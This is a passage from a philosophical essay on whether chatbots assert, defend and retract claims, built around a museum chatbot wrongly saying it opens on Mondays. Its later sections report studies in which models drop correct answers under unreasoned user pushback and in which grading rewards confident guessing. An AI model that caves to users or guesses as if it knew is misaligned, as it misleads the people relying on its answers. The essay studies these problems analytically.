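The conclusion also applies only to a narrow sense of "assertion", a word Almotahari reserves for a particular way of passing on knowledge. Almotahari accepts that young children make assertions in the everyday sense without being cooperative speakers. The argument therefore doesn't rule out that the chatbot asserted, in the everyday sense, that the museum was open on Mondays.

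### Degenerate speech acts and characters

Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on “LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons”*, calls the outputs of language models "degenerate speech acts". They have the outward form of assertions, including reasons and retractions, but nobody takes on the commitments that give an assertion its force. Austin described speech acts that fail because some condition is not met, as when a person with no authority tries to name a ship. Sambrotta regards chatbot outputs as a special case of such failure, in which a system routinely imitates the act. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* presents a dilemma between denying that chatbots speak and broadening the notion of responsibility.

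Sambrotta rejects proto-assertion because a toddler partly grasps the norms for giving and asking for reasons, while a language model, according to Sambrotta, doesn't grasp them at all. It responds instead to norms about which words tend to occur together. Further training would then make the model better at imitating assertion without bringing it any closer to asserting. This account fits pretraining better than it fits fine-tuning for correctness. Sambrotta replies that the norms remain statistical even with feedback on correctness, but this seems to confuse how training adjusts a model with what the training rewards.

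Sambrotta uses Mallory's idea of make-believe to explain why people treat degenerate speech acts as if they were assertions. The explanation therefore also faces the problem that some users aren't pretending.

Role-play accounts offer another way to deny that the model asserts anything. Murray Shanahan and colleagues have described chatbots as playing characters, and Weizenbaum had already compared ELIZA's script to the rules an improvising actor follows. On this view, the character of a helpful museum assistant said that the museum was open, much as Hamlet says things, and the language model only played the part. This explains how one model can be a courteous guide on one website and a pirate on another. It also fits Mallory's observation that Siri has remained the same character while its underlying software has changed.

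But someone playing a part can still make assertions. A museum guide dressed as a Roman soldier might tell visitors, in character, that he has marched from Gaul and that the toilets are behind the east gate. He asserts only the second, and visitors can complain if it is wrong. So a role-play account can deny that the model asserts anything only if whatever is playing the part is incapable of meaning what it says, which is again a question about agency.

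Magnus and colleagues doubt that most conversations with chatbots are role-play. The makers of Replika, a companion chatbot, advertise it as "the AI companion who cares", which invites users to see it as more than a character in a game. And people usually ask general-purpose chatbots about the real world.

### Relying on an answer that nobody gave

If nobody has vouched for the reply about Mondays, the visitor needs some other reason to believe it. Almotahari suggests that language models may be indicators, like reliable clocks, or that they pass on knowledge somewhat as macaques do with their signals. Mallory's comparison with calculators supports a similar view. A user can reasonably rely on a chatbot if its outputs on that kind of question are usually true and the user has some evidence of this.

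This explains much of what sensible users do. They trust a chatbot more about the capital of Burkina Faso than about a small museum's opening hours, and they check its sources when a mistake would be serious. But it is harder to get evidence of a chatbot's reliability than of a clock's. A clock that is right at noon is probably still right at one, but a chatbot that gets every capital right may be wrong about the museum's Monday hours. Most visitors have no record of the museum chatbot's past answers. They rely on it because the museum put it on its website, much as people trust a clock in a station more than one in a junk shop.

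The visitor's complaint is more difficult to explain. Someone who denies that anything was asserted can still blame the museum for negligence if it offered an unreliable chatbot. But suppose the museum had tested the chatbot thoroughly and kept its records up to date, and the false reply about Monday was one of the chatbot's very rare mistakes. If the chatbot is only an indicator, nobody has done anything wrong and the visitor was unlucky. Most visitors would still think they had been told something false, and would expect the museum to correct it.

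## Can a language model commit itself to what it says?

A visitor who expects a museum chatbot's false reply to be corrected assumes that somebody is responsible for it. On the commitment account, a speaker makes an assertion by taking on that responsibility. This account looks more promising for chatbots than accounts based on belief and intention, because a model can defend or retract a claim whatever its inner states are like. But people who take responsibility for their claims usually also have something to lose if they are wrong.

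### Keeping score

In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady summarise Robert Brandom's version of the theory. A speaker who makes a claim takes on a commitment to justify it and to accept what follows from it. Someone who claims that an object is pure copper ought to agree that it conducts electricity and deny that it is aluminium. Listeners keep track of each speaker's commitments and of which ones the speaker is *entitled* to, meaning has the authority to claim. Brandom calls this "deontic scorekeeping", where "deontic" refers to what people may or must do. If a museum guard says that the museum is open on Mondays, a visitor can hold the guard to what follows, that the doors will be unlocked that day. A leaflet that lists the museum as closed on Mondays puts the guard's entitlement in doubt until the guard explains the conflict or withdraws the claim.

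A speaker's standing also depends on recognition by others. I may think I am a good chess player, but I have that status only if the players I regard as good agree. Chatbots have some of this recognition, since many users treat them as owing an explanation for what they say. But the recognition has to be mutual, and it is unclear what a model would have to do to recognise a user as a fair judge of its claims. Giving way whenever the user objects would not be enough.

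The consequences of a claim include actions. Brandom describes a two-year-old who says "The house is on fire" but doesn't grab a favourite toy and leave, and so doesn't understand what the words mean. Sparrow and Flenady make a similar point about ChatGPT, which could report that red things are coloured but could not stop at a red light. Their point is less convincing now that models work as agents. An agent that concludes that the museum's opening-hours page is wrong can then correct it. Sparrow and Flenady would reply that nobody could hold the agent responsible if it failed to do so.

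### Two kinds of responsibility

In *The definition of assertion*, Marsili points out that philosophers have used "commitment" to mean two things. *Discursive responsibility*, which Brandom stresses, is the duty to show that a claim is true or withdraw it when fairly challenged. *Accountability*, which comes from Peirce, is liability to penalties, including criticism, if the claim is false.

A speaker may be open to blame for a false claim without having to defend it, and vice versa. Suppose someone at a work dinner says of two absent colleagues, "I bet that they are in bed together right at this moment", knowing that they are not. The others can't demand proof, because the speaker presented the claim as a guess, but they can blame the speaker for a malicious falsehood. Someone who agrees to argue, for the sake of debate, that eating children is commendable has to defend the claim but can't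 be blamed for saying something false.

On Marsili's definition, a speaker asserts a proposition by uttering an expression with that content, thereby presenting the proposition as true and taking on both responsibilities for it. Presenting a proposition as true means performing an act that counts as incorrect if the proposition is false. Marsili added the requirement to present the proposition as true because of an example from the philosopher Peter Pagin. Someone who says "I hereby commit myself to the following proposition: Socrates never existed" accepts the responsibilities, but doesn't quite claim that Socrates never existed.

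If the words "Yes, the museum is open on Mondays" have their usual meaning, they satisfy the first part of the definition. They also seem to present that claim as true, since anyone who found the museum closed on a Monday would call the reply wrong. The main question is whether the chatbot takes on the responsibilities. Marsili leaves open whether a speaker must do so knowingly and intentionally. If so, whether the chatbot meets the definition depends partly on whether models have intentions, which is disputed.

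Marsili's test for discursive responsibility is whether a listener can properly ask "Is that true?" The test separates claims from guesses, because a person who has only guessed can reply that they don't know. The visitor can ask the chatbot this question, and would be annoyed to hear that it was guessing. But this shows only that someone owes the visitor an answer, because the visitor might ask the museum's staff the same question with the same right to a reply.

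### The testimony gap

Sparrow and Flenady argue that the chatbot cannot be the one who owes the answer. Their argument has five steps:

1. To assert something is to perform an action for which the speaker is responsible.
2. Nobody can hold a machine morally responsible for what it does.
3. Machines therefore cannot assert or testify, and their outputs do not by themselves give anyone a reason to believe anything.
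4. So either a person vouches for an output, or it is worthless as evidence.
5. The person who vouches often cannot check the output, and may end up answerable for a claim they were in no position to stand behind.

Most writers on the ethics of AI accept that machines are not morally responsible. Sparrow and Flenady explain this by arguing that holding someone responsible makes sense only if we can imagine them feeling remorse or suffering punishment. People tell remorse from irritation by faces and voices, and a machine that looks like a filing cabinet has neither. They add that their argument requires only that machines are not moral agents, whatever the explanation.

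The argument may use "responsible" in two senses. Brandom's speaker is responsible for giving reasons, whereas the consensus about machines concerns blame and punishment. Marsili's examples show that a speaker can owe reasons without being open to blame. Sparrow and Flenady reply in effect that people both owe reasons and are open to blame. People feel shame at missing an obvious detail, and professionals can face punishment for serious errors of judgement. But this doesn't show that anything that owes reasons must also be open to blame. The argument is stronger when combined with Marsili's definition, which also requires accountability.

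An output that no one vouches for also seems to have some worth, since it can be evidence even if it carries no authority of its own. Brandom imagines a parrot that reliably squawks "That is red!" at red things. He allows that a listener can infer from the squawk that something red is nearby, as they could from a light sensor, but they can't take the parrot's word for it. Sparrow and Flenady similarly allow that a person may form beliefs by observing a machine's record, at their own risk.

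Sparrow and Flenady think this gap usually goes unnoticed because somebody has already vouched for the machine. On their view, a visitor who trusts the museum's chatbot is trusting the people who put it there. Staff who answer a complaint with "the chatbot said so" are offering an excuse. To justify the claim, they would need grounds for thinking the chatbot reliable, such as a good record in tests. The wider community decides who is qualified to vouch, and it can change its mind, much as later judges can overturn a precedent, so they conclude that the gap can only be "plastered over".

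Löhr argues in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* that the people behind a chatbot cannot always take responsibility for what it says, because speakers owe the truth to particular listeners. Someone who tells you that the bank is open on Sundays owes it to you to be right, whereas a negligent driver answers to the whole community. Löhr imagines a future version of Amazon's Alexa, sold with a warning that it needs about a year to adapt to its owner. If it wrongly says that the sun is shining, Amazon may fairly reply that the device is not defective and is still learning. Löhr concludes that the responsibility seems to belong to Alexa, and would rather broaden our notion of responsibility than deny that Alexa speaks.

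Much of this example's force comes from the warning. A museum can't ask visitors to put up with wrong opening hours for a year while its chatbot learns. An organisation can also owe a correction to a particular visitor, so the chatbot isn't the only possible holder of a duty owed to one listener.

### Something to lose

Butlin and Viebahn's argument that chatbots cannot make assertions relies on sanctions, not on moral responsibility in general. As Williams and Bayne set it out, people can sanction a speaker only if they track the speaker's credibility, the speaker is sensitive to that tracking, and losing credibility is bad for the speaker.

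Users and researchers keep track of how reliable chatbots are. Butlin and Viebahn also accept that some models are sensitive to people's assessments, because fine-tuning on human feedback changes how they respond. But this sensitivity is rather indirect, since the model behind a museum's chatbot doesn't change when a visitor stops believing what it says.

Their example of a self-recalibrating thermometer supports requiring harm as well. The thermometer meets the first two conditions, but it seems wrong to say that its users are sanctioning it. Butlin and Viebahn think this is because nothing is bad for a thermometer. They say that nothing is bad for LaMDA or Sparrow either, two earlier chatbots from Google and DeepMind. They suggest that a system would probably have to be conscious, or care about something in itself or its surroundings, to have interests.

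The thermometer example may not show that assertion requires interests, however. Suppose Brandom's parrot gets a nut whenever it is right, but after several mistakes its trainer stops listening and handing out nuts. The trainer tracks the parrot's credibility, the parrot responds, and losing credibility is bad for it. But it still isn't asserting that anything is red. Butlin and Viebahn can accept this, since they claim only that sanctions are necessary for assertion. But the thermometer may fail to assert anything for the same reason as the parrot, which is that it can't give reasons or take anything back. To find out whether interests matter separately, we would need a machine that can do both but has no interests. A chatbot may be such a machine, so the thermometer example can't settle the dispute about chatbots.

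Marsili's notion of accountability is less demanding, because it requires only that others may criticise the speaker, even if their criticism can't hurt the speaker. Someone who lies from an isolated public phone may know that nobody will trace the call, but is still liable to blame in principle. The same goes for someone who lies in an anonymous online comment. These examples don't help the chatbot meet Butlin and Viebahn's condition, because the caller would suffer if caught, whereas the chatbot doesn't suffer even though everyone knows it gave the wrong answer.

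A dying person who no longer cares what anyone thinks can obviously still make assertions, which is a harder case for Butlin and Viebahn. They could reply that their requirement concerns the kind of being that can assert, and that losing credibility can harm people in general. This reply is reasonable, but it weakens the link between sanctions and any particular assertion.

Williams and Bayne reply to worries about norms partly by arguing that a speaker needs only an implicit grasp of them. Chatbots mostly behave as the norms of assertion require, so their algorithms plausibly encode those norms. The algorithms could also encode scorekeeping, since a model can compare a new sentence with everything earlier in the conversation. This is a good answer to the objection that chatbots cannot follow the norms, but following them doesn't make losing credibility bad for the chatbot.

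They also argue that being open to sanction comes in degrees, and that losing credibility isn't bad for young children in any robust sense either. The claim about children seems doubtful, because a child whose parents stop believing her when she says her stomach hurts is worse off, even if she has no idea what a reputation is. She has plenty of interests but a weak grasp of the norms, while a chatbot seems to have a good grasp of the norms but few interests, if any. Even if being open to sanction comes in degrees, a chatbot must have some interests to be open to it at all.

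Butlin and Viebahn require the sanctions to come from those who deal with the speaker. Retraining or withdrawing a model might be a penalty, but a museum visitor can't do either. Retraining also closely resembles recalibrating the thermometer after enough complaints. If recalibration is maintenance rather than punishment, so is retraining, unless it makes the model worse off. Taking a museum's chatbot offline most obviously harms the museum.

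A better reply appeals to long-running agents. Suppose an agent needs museum staff to act on its reports about the museum's web pages. If they stop believing it, it will fail at its task, which would frustrate a goal that guides its behaviour. Whether this is *bad for* the agent depends on whether pursuing a goal in this way amounts to caring about it. Butlin and Viebahn's opponents would have to argue that it does.

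### When the user objects

The duty to defend or withdraw a claim is easier to investigate. Schlangen (2025) proposed in a keynote talk that researchers set aside unclear notions such as "understanding" and compare how human and machine assertions work. In *Factuality Beyond Reference in LLMs*, Poibeau similarly turns to commitment and accountability because a model can refer successfully and still produce false or unstable propositions.

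Poor performance wouldn't prove that models have no such duty, since a stubborn guard who never admits mistakes still ought to admit them. But it would make little sense to impose the duty on something that couldn't tell a good challenge from a bad one.

*AssertBench* (Lee and Chowdhary 2025) tested seven models from Anthropic and OpenAI on 2,000 true statements. Each statement appeared in three prompts. In one the user claimed to know it was correct, in another the user claimed to know it was incorrect, and in the third the user claimed not to know. The models had to agree or disagree with the statement, explain why, and state their confidence. The "assertion rate" was the share of statements on which a model gave the same verdict whether the user called the statement correct or incorrect, even if that verdict was wrong.

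Most models shifted their answers toward the user's view. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini rose by over 35% when the user endorsed the true statement and fell by nearly 30% when the user denied it. Claude 3.5 Haiku was the exception and became more accurate in both cases. Six of the seven models were more consistent about statements they had misjudged under the neutral prompt than about those they had judged correctly, so a model's consistency was a poor indicator of what it knew.

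These models are now old. The more important limitation here is that each prompt started a new conversation, so the model had not yet claimed anything when the user spoke. *AssertBench* therefore measures whether a user's opinion sways a model's verdict, not whether the model stands by what it has already told someone.

Other studies challenge an answer after the model has given it. In a 2024 study cited in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), models reversed their answers about 46% of the time when a user asked "Are you sure?" *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) found a reversal rate of 4–11% for the same question, but false counter-claims changed 15–34% of answers. The two studies used different models and tasks, so the lower rate doesn't show that models have become more likely to stand by their answers.

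Why a model reverses its answer matters more than how often it does so. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) compared models before and after the later stages of training. When a user asked "Are you sure?", the models that had only been pretrained mostly kept their correct answers. The released versions gave up more than half of the answers they held loosely, and between 6% and 52% of those they held most firmly. When the user instead proposed a wrong alternative in a second message, the released versions adopted it on 61–100% of questions they could otherwise answer. For several of them, how certain they had been made little difference. The paper calls this compliance, because someone responding to evidence would give up a loosely held answer more readily than a firm one. Qwen2.5 Instruct did give up its loosely held answers more readily, and followed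 the user on only about a quarter of its firmest ones.

This result is awkward for those who think a chatbot can commit itself to what it says. Fine-tuning is supposed to give a model's sentences the function of being true, but here it also seems to have made models abandon true answers for no good reason. *Not One Belief* (2026) adds that challenges that give no reason lead models to drop correct answers but not to correct wrong ones, which in a speaker would amount to retracting the wrong claims.

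An experiment on a single model in *Position Matters More Than Channel* (Ni, 2026) bears on whether a model treats a claim as its own. Ni had Qwen3.5-27B answer multiple-choice questions, then showed it its own reasoning and answer, followed by advice to choose a different answer. In some trials the reasoning and answer appeared as the model's previous turn, and in others as another participant's solution. When they were correct, they protected the model against bad advice equally well in both cases. They removed most of the effect of a wrong claim made without argument, and about half the effect of one with a persuasive false argument. But when the model's original answer was wrong, showing it again with its reasoning made the error harder to correct. A note that gave the right answer without argument then fixed only 23% of errors, compared with 80% when the earlier work was not shown.

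If the model had been committed to its answer, it should have mattered whether the model wrote it. Ni's result suggests that the text itself provided the protection and that authorship added nothing. This is evidence against the idea that the model treats the answer as its own commitment. It isn't evidence that the model ignores reasons, since a sensible person would also give a good solution the same weight whoever wrote it.

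The newest models are still often sycophantic, meaning too ready to please the user, but instructions make a large difference. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and found that a system prompt telling them to put accuracy first reduced sycophancy in all eight, though it also made most of them colder or more paternalistic. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that each of 102 models gave more reasons for a person's initial leaning than against it, with no trend towards more sycophancy over time. That study covered personal decisions, so it is weaker evidence about factual claims. If one line in the museum's instructions can decide whether its chatbot stands by an answer, the chatbot's firmness is partly the museum's policy. But when an employer tells a timid guard to stand firm, the guard's claims are still the guard's own.

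Most of these figures measure only whether a model changed its answer. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* points out that a model that apologises while holding its position gets the same score as one that pushes back. To assess discursive responsibility, we also need to know whether the model showed that its claim was true.

### Whether a correction lasts

When a visitor corrects a museum's chatbot, it may reply, "I apologise, we are closed on Mondays. I will be more careful in future," and still give the next visitor the same wrong answer. In *Chatbot apologies*, Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz describe apologies as ways of expressing remorse, taking responsibility and repairing trust. An apology followed by the same mistake does little to repair trust. The promise to be more careful is worse, because nothing in the conversation gave the chatbot a way to keep it.

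A speaker who retracts a claim no longer has to defend it to that listener, but if they retracted it for good reason, they also lose the entitlement to make it to anyone else. On Brandom's picture, the guard can't concede to one visitor that the museum is closed on Mondays and then tell another that it is open, unless something has changed. The chatbot's correction can bind it in this way within one conversation, but somebody usually has to make the correction last beyond that, for instance by fixing the museum's records. If museum staff do so, it is most natural to say that the museum has honoured the retraction.

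A museum chatbot that corrects a mistake for one visitor and repeats it to the next may still have retracted its claim. A guard with severe amnesia might do the same, and he would presumably still be making claims and sincerely withdrawing them. The comparison is limited, though, because we know the guard is the same person in both conversations. With the chatbot, it is unclear whether the correction was made by the underlying model, the museum's version of it, or something that exists only for the length of the chat.

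### What would settle it

Better experiments could largely settle whether models can do what the duty to defend or withdraw a claim requires. Researchers could give a model true and false claims to defend, and vary whether each challenge contains a good reason, a bad one or none. They could then check whether the model stops relying on a withdrawn claim in its own later actions, and whether the correction reaches other users. A model that did well on these tests would meet the duty better than many people do. Those who think the model can commit itself would still need to explain why the duty belongs to the model and not the museum. Their case would be stronger if models began to treat their own earlier claims differently from other people's.

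To be liable to blame, a speaker may have to be capable of being worse off for losing credibility, or it may be enough that others can fairly criticise it. This is a philosophical question that no experiment on chatbots can answer. If fair criticism is enough, the remaining dispute is whether blaming a chatbot is ever fair or is just a way of reporting a fault. If the speaker must be capable of being worse off, the relevant evidence is about whether chatbots are conscious or care about anything. Giving the right opening hours every day for years would then bring a chatbot no closer to asserting them.

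## Norms of truth, belief and knowledge applied to generated statements

The commitment account concerns what a speaker owes after making a claim, while Williamson's account defines assertion by a rule about when a speaker may assert something. A chatbot's record of right and wrong answers doesn't show whether it is subject to that rule, because it could break a rule that applies to it, as a speeding driver does, or comply with one that doesn't.

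Philosophers disagree about what the rule is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out four main candidates:

- *Truth:* assert *p* only if *p* is true.
- *Belief:* assert *p* only if you believe *p*.
- *Justification:* assert *p* only if you are justified in believing *p*.
- *Knowledge:* assert *p* only if you know *p*.

### The case for each norm, and a counterexample

A false assertion seems wrong in some way even when the speaker was careful, and the truth norm explains this most directly. But suppose a woman who has owned a cat for years tells a friend "I have a cat at home", unaware that burglars have just stolen it. The truth norm forbids her remark, yet would have permitted her to say that she had no cat, although she had no reason to think so. Keith DeRose replies that she broke the rule but has a good excuse, a reply that also defends the knowledge norm. Critics answer that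 if a reasonable belief is enough to make her remark acceptable, the rule should require only a reasonable belief.

Moorean sentences such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" support the belief norm, because the speaker makes an assertion and then admits that it breaks the norm. But the norm seems too permissive, since it allows people to assert anything they have a hunch about. It may also be too strict, because Lackey's creationist teacher, who teaches evolution without believing it, seems to be doing what a teacher should.

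The justification norm gives the expected verdict on the cat owner, the hunch and the teacher, but it has more trouble with lotteries. Suppose a million tickets were sold and the draw has taken place, but nobody in the room has heard the result. It seems wrong to tell a ticket holder flatly "Your ticket did not win", even though a 999,999 in a million chance of being right looks like excellent justification. Defenders of the norm can reply that probability alone is the wrong kind of justification, and some philosophers deny that the remark is always improper.

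The lottery case is good evidence for the knowledge norm, because the speaker doesn't know that the ticket lost. The norm also explains why "It is raining, but I don't know that it is" sounds odd, and why people respond to assertions with "How do you know?", which assumes that the speaker knows. This last argument is weak, because people also ask "How can you be certain?", and by the same reasoning assertion would require certainty. The usual counterexample to the knowledge norm is a clock that stopped at 4:35 some days ago. If someone happens to look at it at 4:35 and tells another person the time, the speaker has a true and justified belief but not knowledge, and seems to have done nothing wrong.

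Early experiments on ordinary speakers supported the stricter norms. John Turri told participants about Maria, whose inventory wrongly lists a 1990 Rolex in her watch collection, and most said she should not tell a guest that she has one. But Maria knows that the inventory sometimes contains mistakes, and "should" can mean "what would serve her purposes" as well as "what the rules allow". When later experimenters dealt with these problems, most participants found false but well-supported assertions permissible. The latest studies therefore support the justification norm, though they haven't ended the dispute.

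### Three answers about Monday

A museum's chatbot might give a visitor the false reply that the museum is open on Mondays. It might also fill a gap in the museum's records with a lucky guess that the museum is closed. Or it might find the museum's current page of opening hours, answer correctly from it and link to it. If the chatbot is the speaker, the norms give these verdicts:

| Norm | False reply | Lucky guess | Well-sourced answer |
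|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | Broken | Kept | Kept |
| Belief | Kept only if the chatbot believes the museum is open | Kept only if the chatbot believes it is closed | Kept only if the chatbot believes it is closed |
| Justification | Arguably kept if the reply came from an old page that looked current; broken if the model filled a gap | Broken | Kept, if a chatbot can have justification |
| Knowledge | Broken | Broken | Kept, if a chatbot can know things |

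A chatbot that fills a gap with what is usual for museums is much like someone who says "Your ticket did not win" before hearing the result, except that the chatbot is usually far less likely to be right. A lucky guess fully satisfies only the truth norm, which is a reason not to treat truth as the only standard. Frigerio (2026) argues in *A Speech-Act Perspective on the Rules of Assertion* that an assertion can be defective because of the speaker's epistemic position or because of the state of the world, and that these defects are independent. The lucky guess has the first defect, and the false reply taken from a page that looked current has the second. This fits how the museum's staff would probably react, since they would want to correct the false reply at once and stop the chatbot from guessing.

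Some of the verdicts change oddly if the museum is the speaker. The museum knows that it closes on Mondays, so the chatbot's lucky guess satisfies all four norms, although the museum's knowledge had nothing to do with the answer. Lackey's version of the justification norm avoids this result. As Zheng and colleagues describe it, the speaker must make the assertion at least partly *because* it is reasonable to believe, and the museum's chatbot didn't answer for that reason.

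Manuel García-Carpintero's version of the knowledge norm permits asserting *p* only if doing so puts the audience in a position to know *p*. This suits chatbots rather well, because it does not require the speaker to have any particular state of mind. A well-sourced answer meets the norm, since the user can follow the link, but a lucky guess does not.

The truth norm is the easiest to check from outside. A study for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good put voters' questions to seven chatbots and AI search tools before the US midterm elections. In October 2026, 13.9% of the answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated, according to McQue's NPR article *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). In 5.9% of answers, the mistake could have led a voter to miss a deadline or turn up on the wrong day. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of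 the findings. An earlier article, Nix's *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (2026), reported that nearly a third of answers were incomplete or outdated, but incomplete answers can still be true.

An error rate cannot show which norm applies, but it can help show whether outputs meet the knowledge norm. If about one answer in seven on a subject is wrong, and the wrong answers look just like the right ones, it is doubtful that the right ones express knowledge.

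### Testing for beliefs

A chatbot can follow the belief norm only if it has beliefs. Researchers look for belief-like states mainly with *probes*. They record a model's internal activity while it processes statements labelled true or false, then train a small classifier, the probe, to tell the two groups apart from that activity alone. If the probe also sorts new statements correctly, the activity carries information about their truth.

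This is not enough to show belief. The probe may have picked up something that only tends to accompany truth, such as how often people repeat a statement, and the model may never use the information. Marks and Tegmark partly addressed both problems in their LLaMA experiments by choosing their statements more carefully and by changing the model's activity as well as reading it. Williams and Bayne also cite Herrmann and Levinstein, who propose four requirements for a belief-like representation: it should be accurate, cohere with the model's other representations, work the same way across subjects, and guide what the model does. A representation can meet each requirement to varying degrees, so whether the model believes something may have no yes-or-no answer.

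Tests on simple facts also do not settle the museum case. If the model takes "open on Mondays" from an old page, a probe might show that the model represents the claim as true, or only that it represents the claim as appearing on the page. Someone who reads out a notice they know is out of date is in the second state.

The belief norm also requires a link between a speaker's inner state and their words, which was weak in older models. In *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024) had OpenAI's models judge political statements that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had already rated. How assertive the models' explanations sounded was only weakly related to how certain the models were internally, and the explanations sounded too confident when internal certainty was low.

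More recent evidence is mixed. The experiments in *Not One Belief* (2026), in which models dropped correct answers after challenges that gave no reason, suggest that whatever lay behind those answers was fragile. But a person who gives in to a pushy friend may keep their original belief, and the models could likewise have changed only their statements. Running a probe before and after the challenge might distinguish these possibilities. The difference matters here because a model would break the belief norm only if it changed its statement without changing its belief.

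### What models expect a speaker to say

Zheng and colleagues' tests of Moore's paradox also bear on the belief norm. The researchers built Moorean sentences from 200 propositions, and most of the 12 models ranked them below ordinary sentences and above outright contradictions, as people do. Rewording the sentences made little difference. The models were lenient when Robin read from the worksheet in the classroom. The classroom setting alone does not explain this, because their judgments of "It's my turn, but I don't believe that", which Robin was not reading, hardly changed.

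The researchers then used 50 of the propositions to test which norm the models associate with speakers. They described 12 situations and asked the models how likely Robin was to say each of four sentences. In the most revealing situation, Robin has engineering evidence that a glass skywalk is safe but believes that it isn't. A justification norm allows her to say that the skywalk is safe, while a belief norm allows her to say that it isn't. Nearly all the models treated the denial as something she would say. The Qwen, Gemma and Claude models fitted the belief norm best, while the K2 models fitted belief and justification equally well when they reasoned before answering.

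The models were less consistent when the researchers reversed the question and asked which situations could have prompted the statement "The skywalk is safe, but I don't believe that". They often included the situation with the engineering evidence, although most had ruled out Robin saying it there. With reasoning switched on, the models accepted between 27% and 58% of the situations they had ruled out for Robin, depending on the model family. Their answers about what a speaker would say therefore fitted a belief norm, but their interpretations of what somebody had said did not consistently fit it.

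The first half of this finding is weaker than it sounds, because the models rated how likely Robin was to say something, not whether she was entitled to say it. People tend to say what they believe, even when their evidence is against it, so a good observer of human behaviour would give similar ratings whichever norm that observer accepted. The ratings are also about Robin, not about the model, which could predict her remarks well and still output sentences about Mondays without regard to any belief of its own.

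### What puts a norm in force

Perhaps a chatbot that outputs a falsehood doesn't break the norm of assertion, because the norm doesn't apply to it. Peter Pagin, whom Williams and Bayne quote, compares assertion to chess. Moving a king and a rook counts as castling only if the rules of chess are in force, and an utterance can be an assertion only if the norm of assertion is in force and applies to it. Pagin doubts that the comparison helps those who define assertion by a norm. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Which Kind of Norm?* explains, chess players can settle a disagreement with a rule book, whereas philosophers cannot agree on the norm of assertion, even though they make assertions all the time. People also seem to recognise an utterance as an assertion before they judge it by a norm.

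If the norm applies to speakers who understand it, chatbots meet the condition in one sense, because they can explain all four norms. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, the Qwen models and Claude Haiku mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of their written reasoning. But a spectator can know the rules of chess without playing, and the mismatch between the models' two sets of judgements suggests that they had learned a fact about odd sentences rather than a rule that they apply to speakers.

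Following the norm implicitly may be enough, as Williams and Bayne suggest, since children assert things without having heard of Williamson's account of assertion. A chatbot's error rate needn't exclude it either. Somebody who makes an illegal chess move in one game out of seven, and takes it back when the opponent objects, is still playing chess, though badly. Only a larger departure, such as moving pawns like bishops against an opponent who doesn't object, means that somebody is not really playing. But behaviour can fit a norm without following it, as when a working calculator never breaks the truth norm. For a chatbot to follow the norm, the norm would have to help explain why the chatbot answers as it does, and training could make that true.

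A third possibility is that the norm applies because other people hold speakers to it. In *Knowledge is Not Our Norm of Assertion*, Graham (2023) treats the norm as a set of social standards that people embrace and enforce, and argues that these require neither knowledge nor truth. People's objections to chatbot errors don't show that chatbots are under such a norm. Drivers also object to a car park sign that is stuck at 86, and enforcing a standard on the operator does not put the sign under a norm of assertion. Butlin and Viebahn would add that people cannot sanction a chatbot that has nothing to lose.

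Chess computers are an awkward case for anyone who uses Pagin's comparison to exclude machines. Most people would say that a chess computer castled, although it doesn't mind losing and may not understand anything. Its designers and its human opponent have put the rules in force for the game, and users might do the same for a conversation with a chatbot. The best response is that no rule of chess requires a player to believe something before castling, whereas the belief and knowledge norms require speakers to believe or know what they say, and other people cannot do that for them. The truth norm has no such requirement, so it is the easiest of the four to extend to a machine.

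### How grading can reward guessing

Any implicit norm a model gets from training depends on what the training rewards. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang, 2025) argues that common ways of grading models reward guessing. Many tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know".

Suppose the museum's records don't mention Mondays and the model has a 60% chance of guessing correctly. With no penalty for errors, a guess earns 0.6 points on average and "I don't know" earns nothing, so the model does better by guessing. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, a guess averages 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, and the model does better by answering "I don't know". In general, with a chance *c* of being right and a penalty *k*, a guess earns *c* − *k*(1 − *c*) on average. This is above zero only when *c* is greater than *k*/(*k* + 1), so a penalty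 of 3 makes guessing worthwhile above 75% and a penalty of 9 above 90%.

Someone with a 60% chance of being right doesn't know the answer, but a test with no penalty for errors favours guessing. A developer who trains or selects models by such tests is therefore working against the knowledge norm, and against the truth norm almost as much. All four norms have the form "assert *p* only if ...", so a model can't break them by staying silent, but on these tests silence scores no better than a falsehood. Kalai and co-authors propose that tests penalise errors and state the penalty in their instructions, so that a model can adjust how readily it answers.

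That would be a clear improvement, but no fixed penalty reproduces the knowledge norm. On a test with a penalty of 3, a model would still gain by stating that a ticket in the million-ticket lottery had lost. Only a penalty above 999,999 points would discourage this, and a model trained under such a penalty would answer hardly any other questions. Penalties come closest to a justification norm whose threshold rises with the stakes, such as Mikkel Gerken's. In one example from the literature on such norms, a host defrosts a curry and remembers, without being quite sure, having made it for a vegan dinner. The host may tell a friend who mildly dislikes cheese that there is none in it, but not a friend with a deadly allergy. A model cannot learn that difference from a test that sets the same penalty for every question.

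The effect of penalties for wrong answers also depends on how accurate the model's confidence is. A model that is right half the time but estimates its chance of being right at 80% will still answer under a penalty of 3, and will lose an average of one point per answer.

### Speaking only with a certificate

*No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* (Jülich, 2026) proposes a stricter rule for machines in high-stakes domains, such as health, legal status and public debate. A system may flatly assert or deny a claim only if it can present a certificate that auditors can check and the public can contest. Otherwise it must answer "Undetermined". The idea comes from the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, who held that mathematicians may assert that something exists only when they have a way to construct it. He would not even let them assert that the digit 7 either does or does not appear infinitely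 often in pi until they had a way to establish which.

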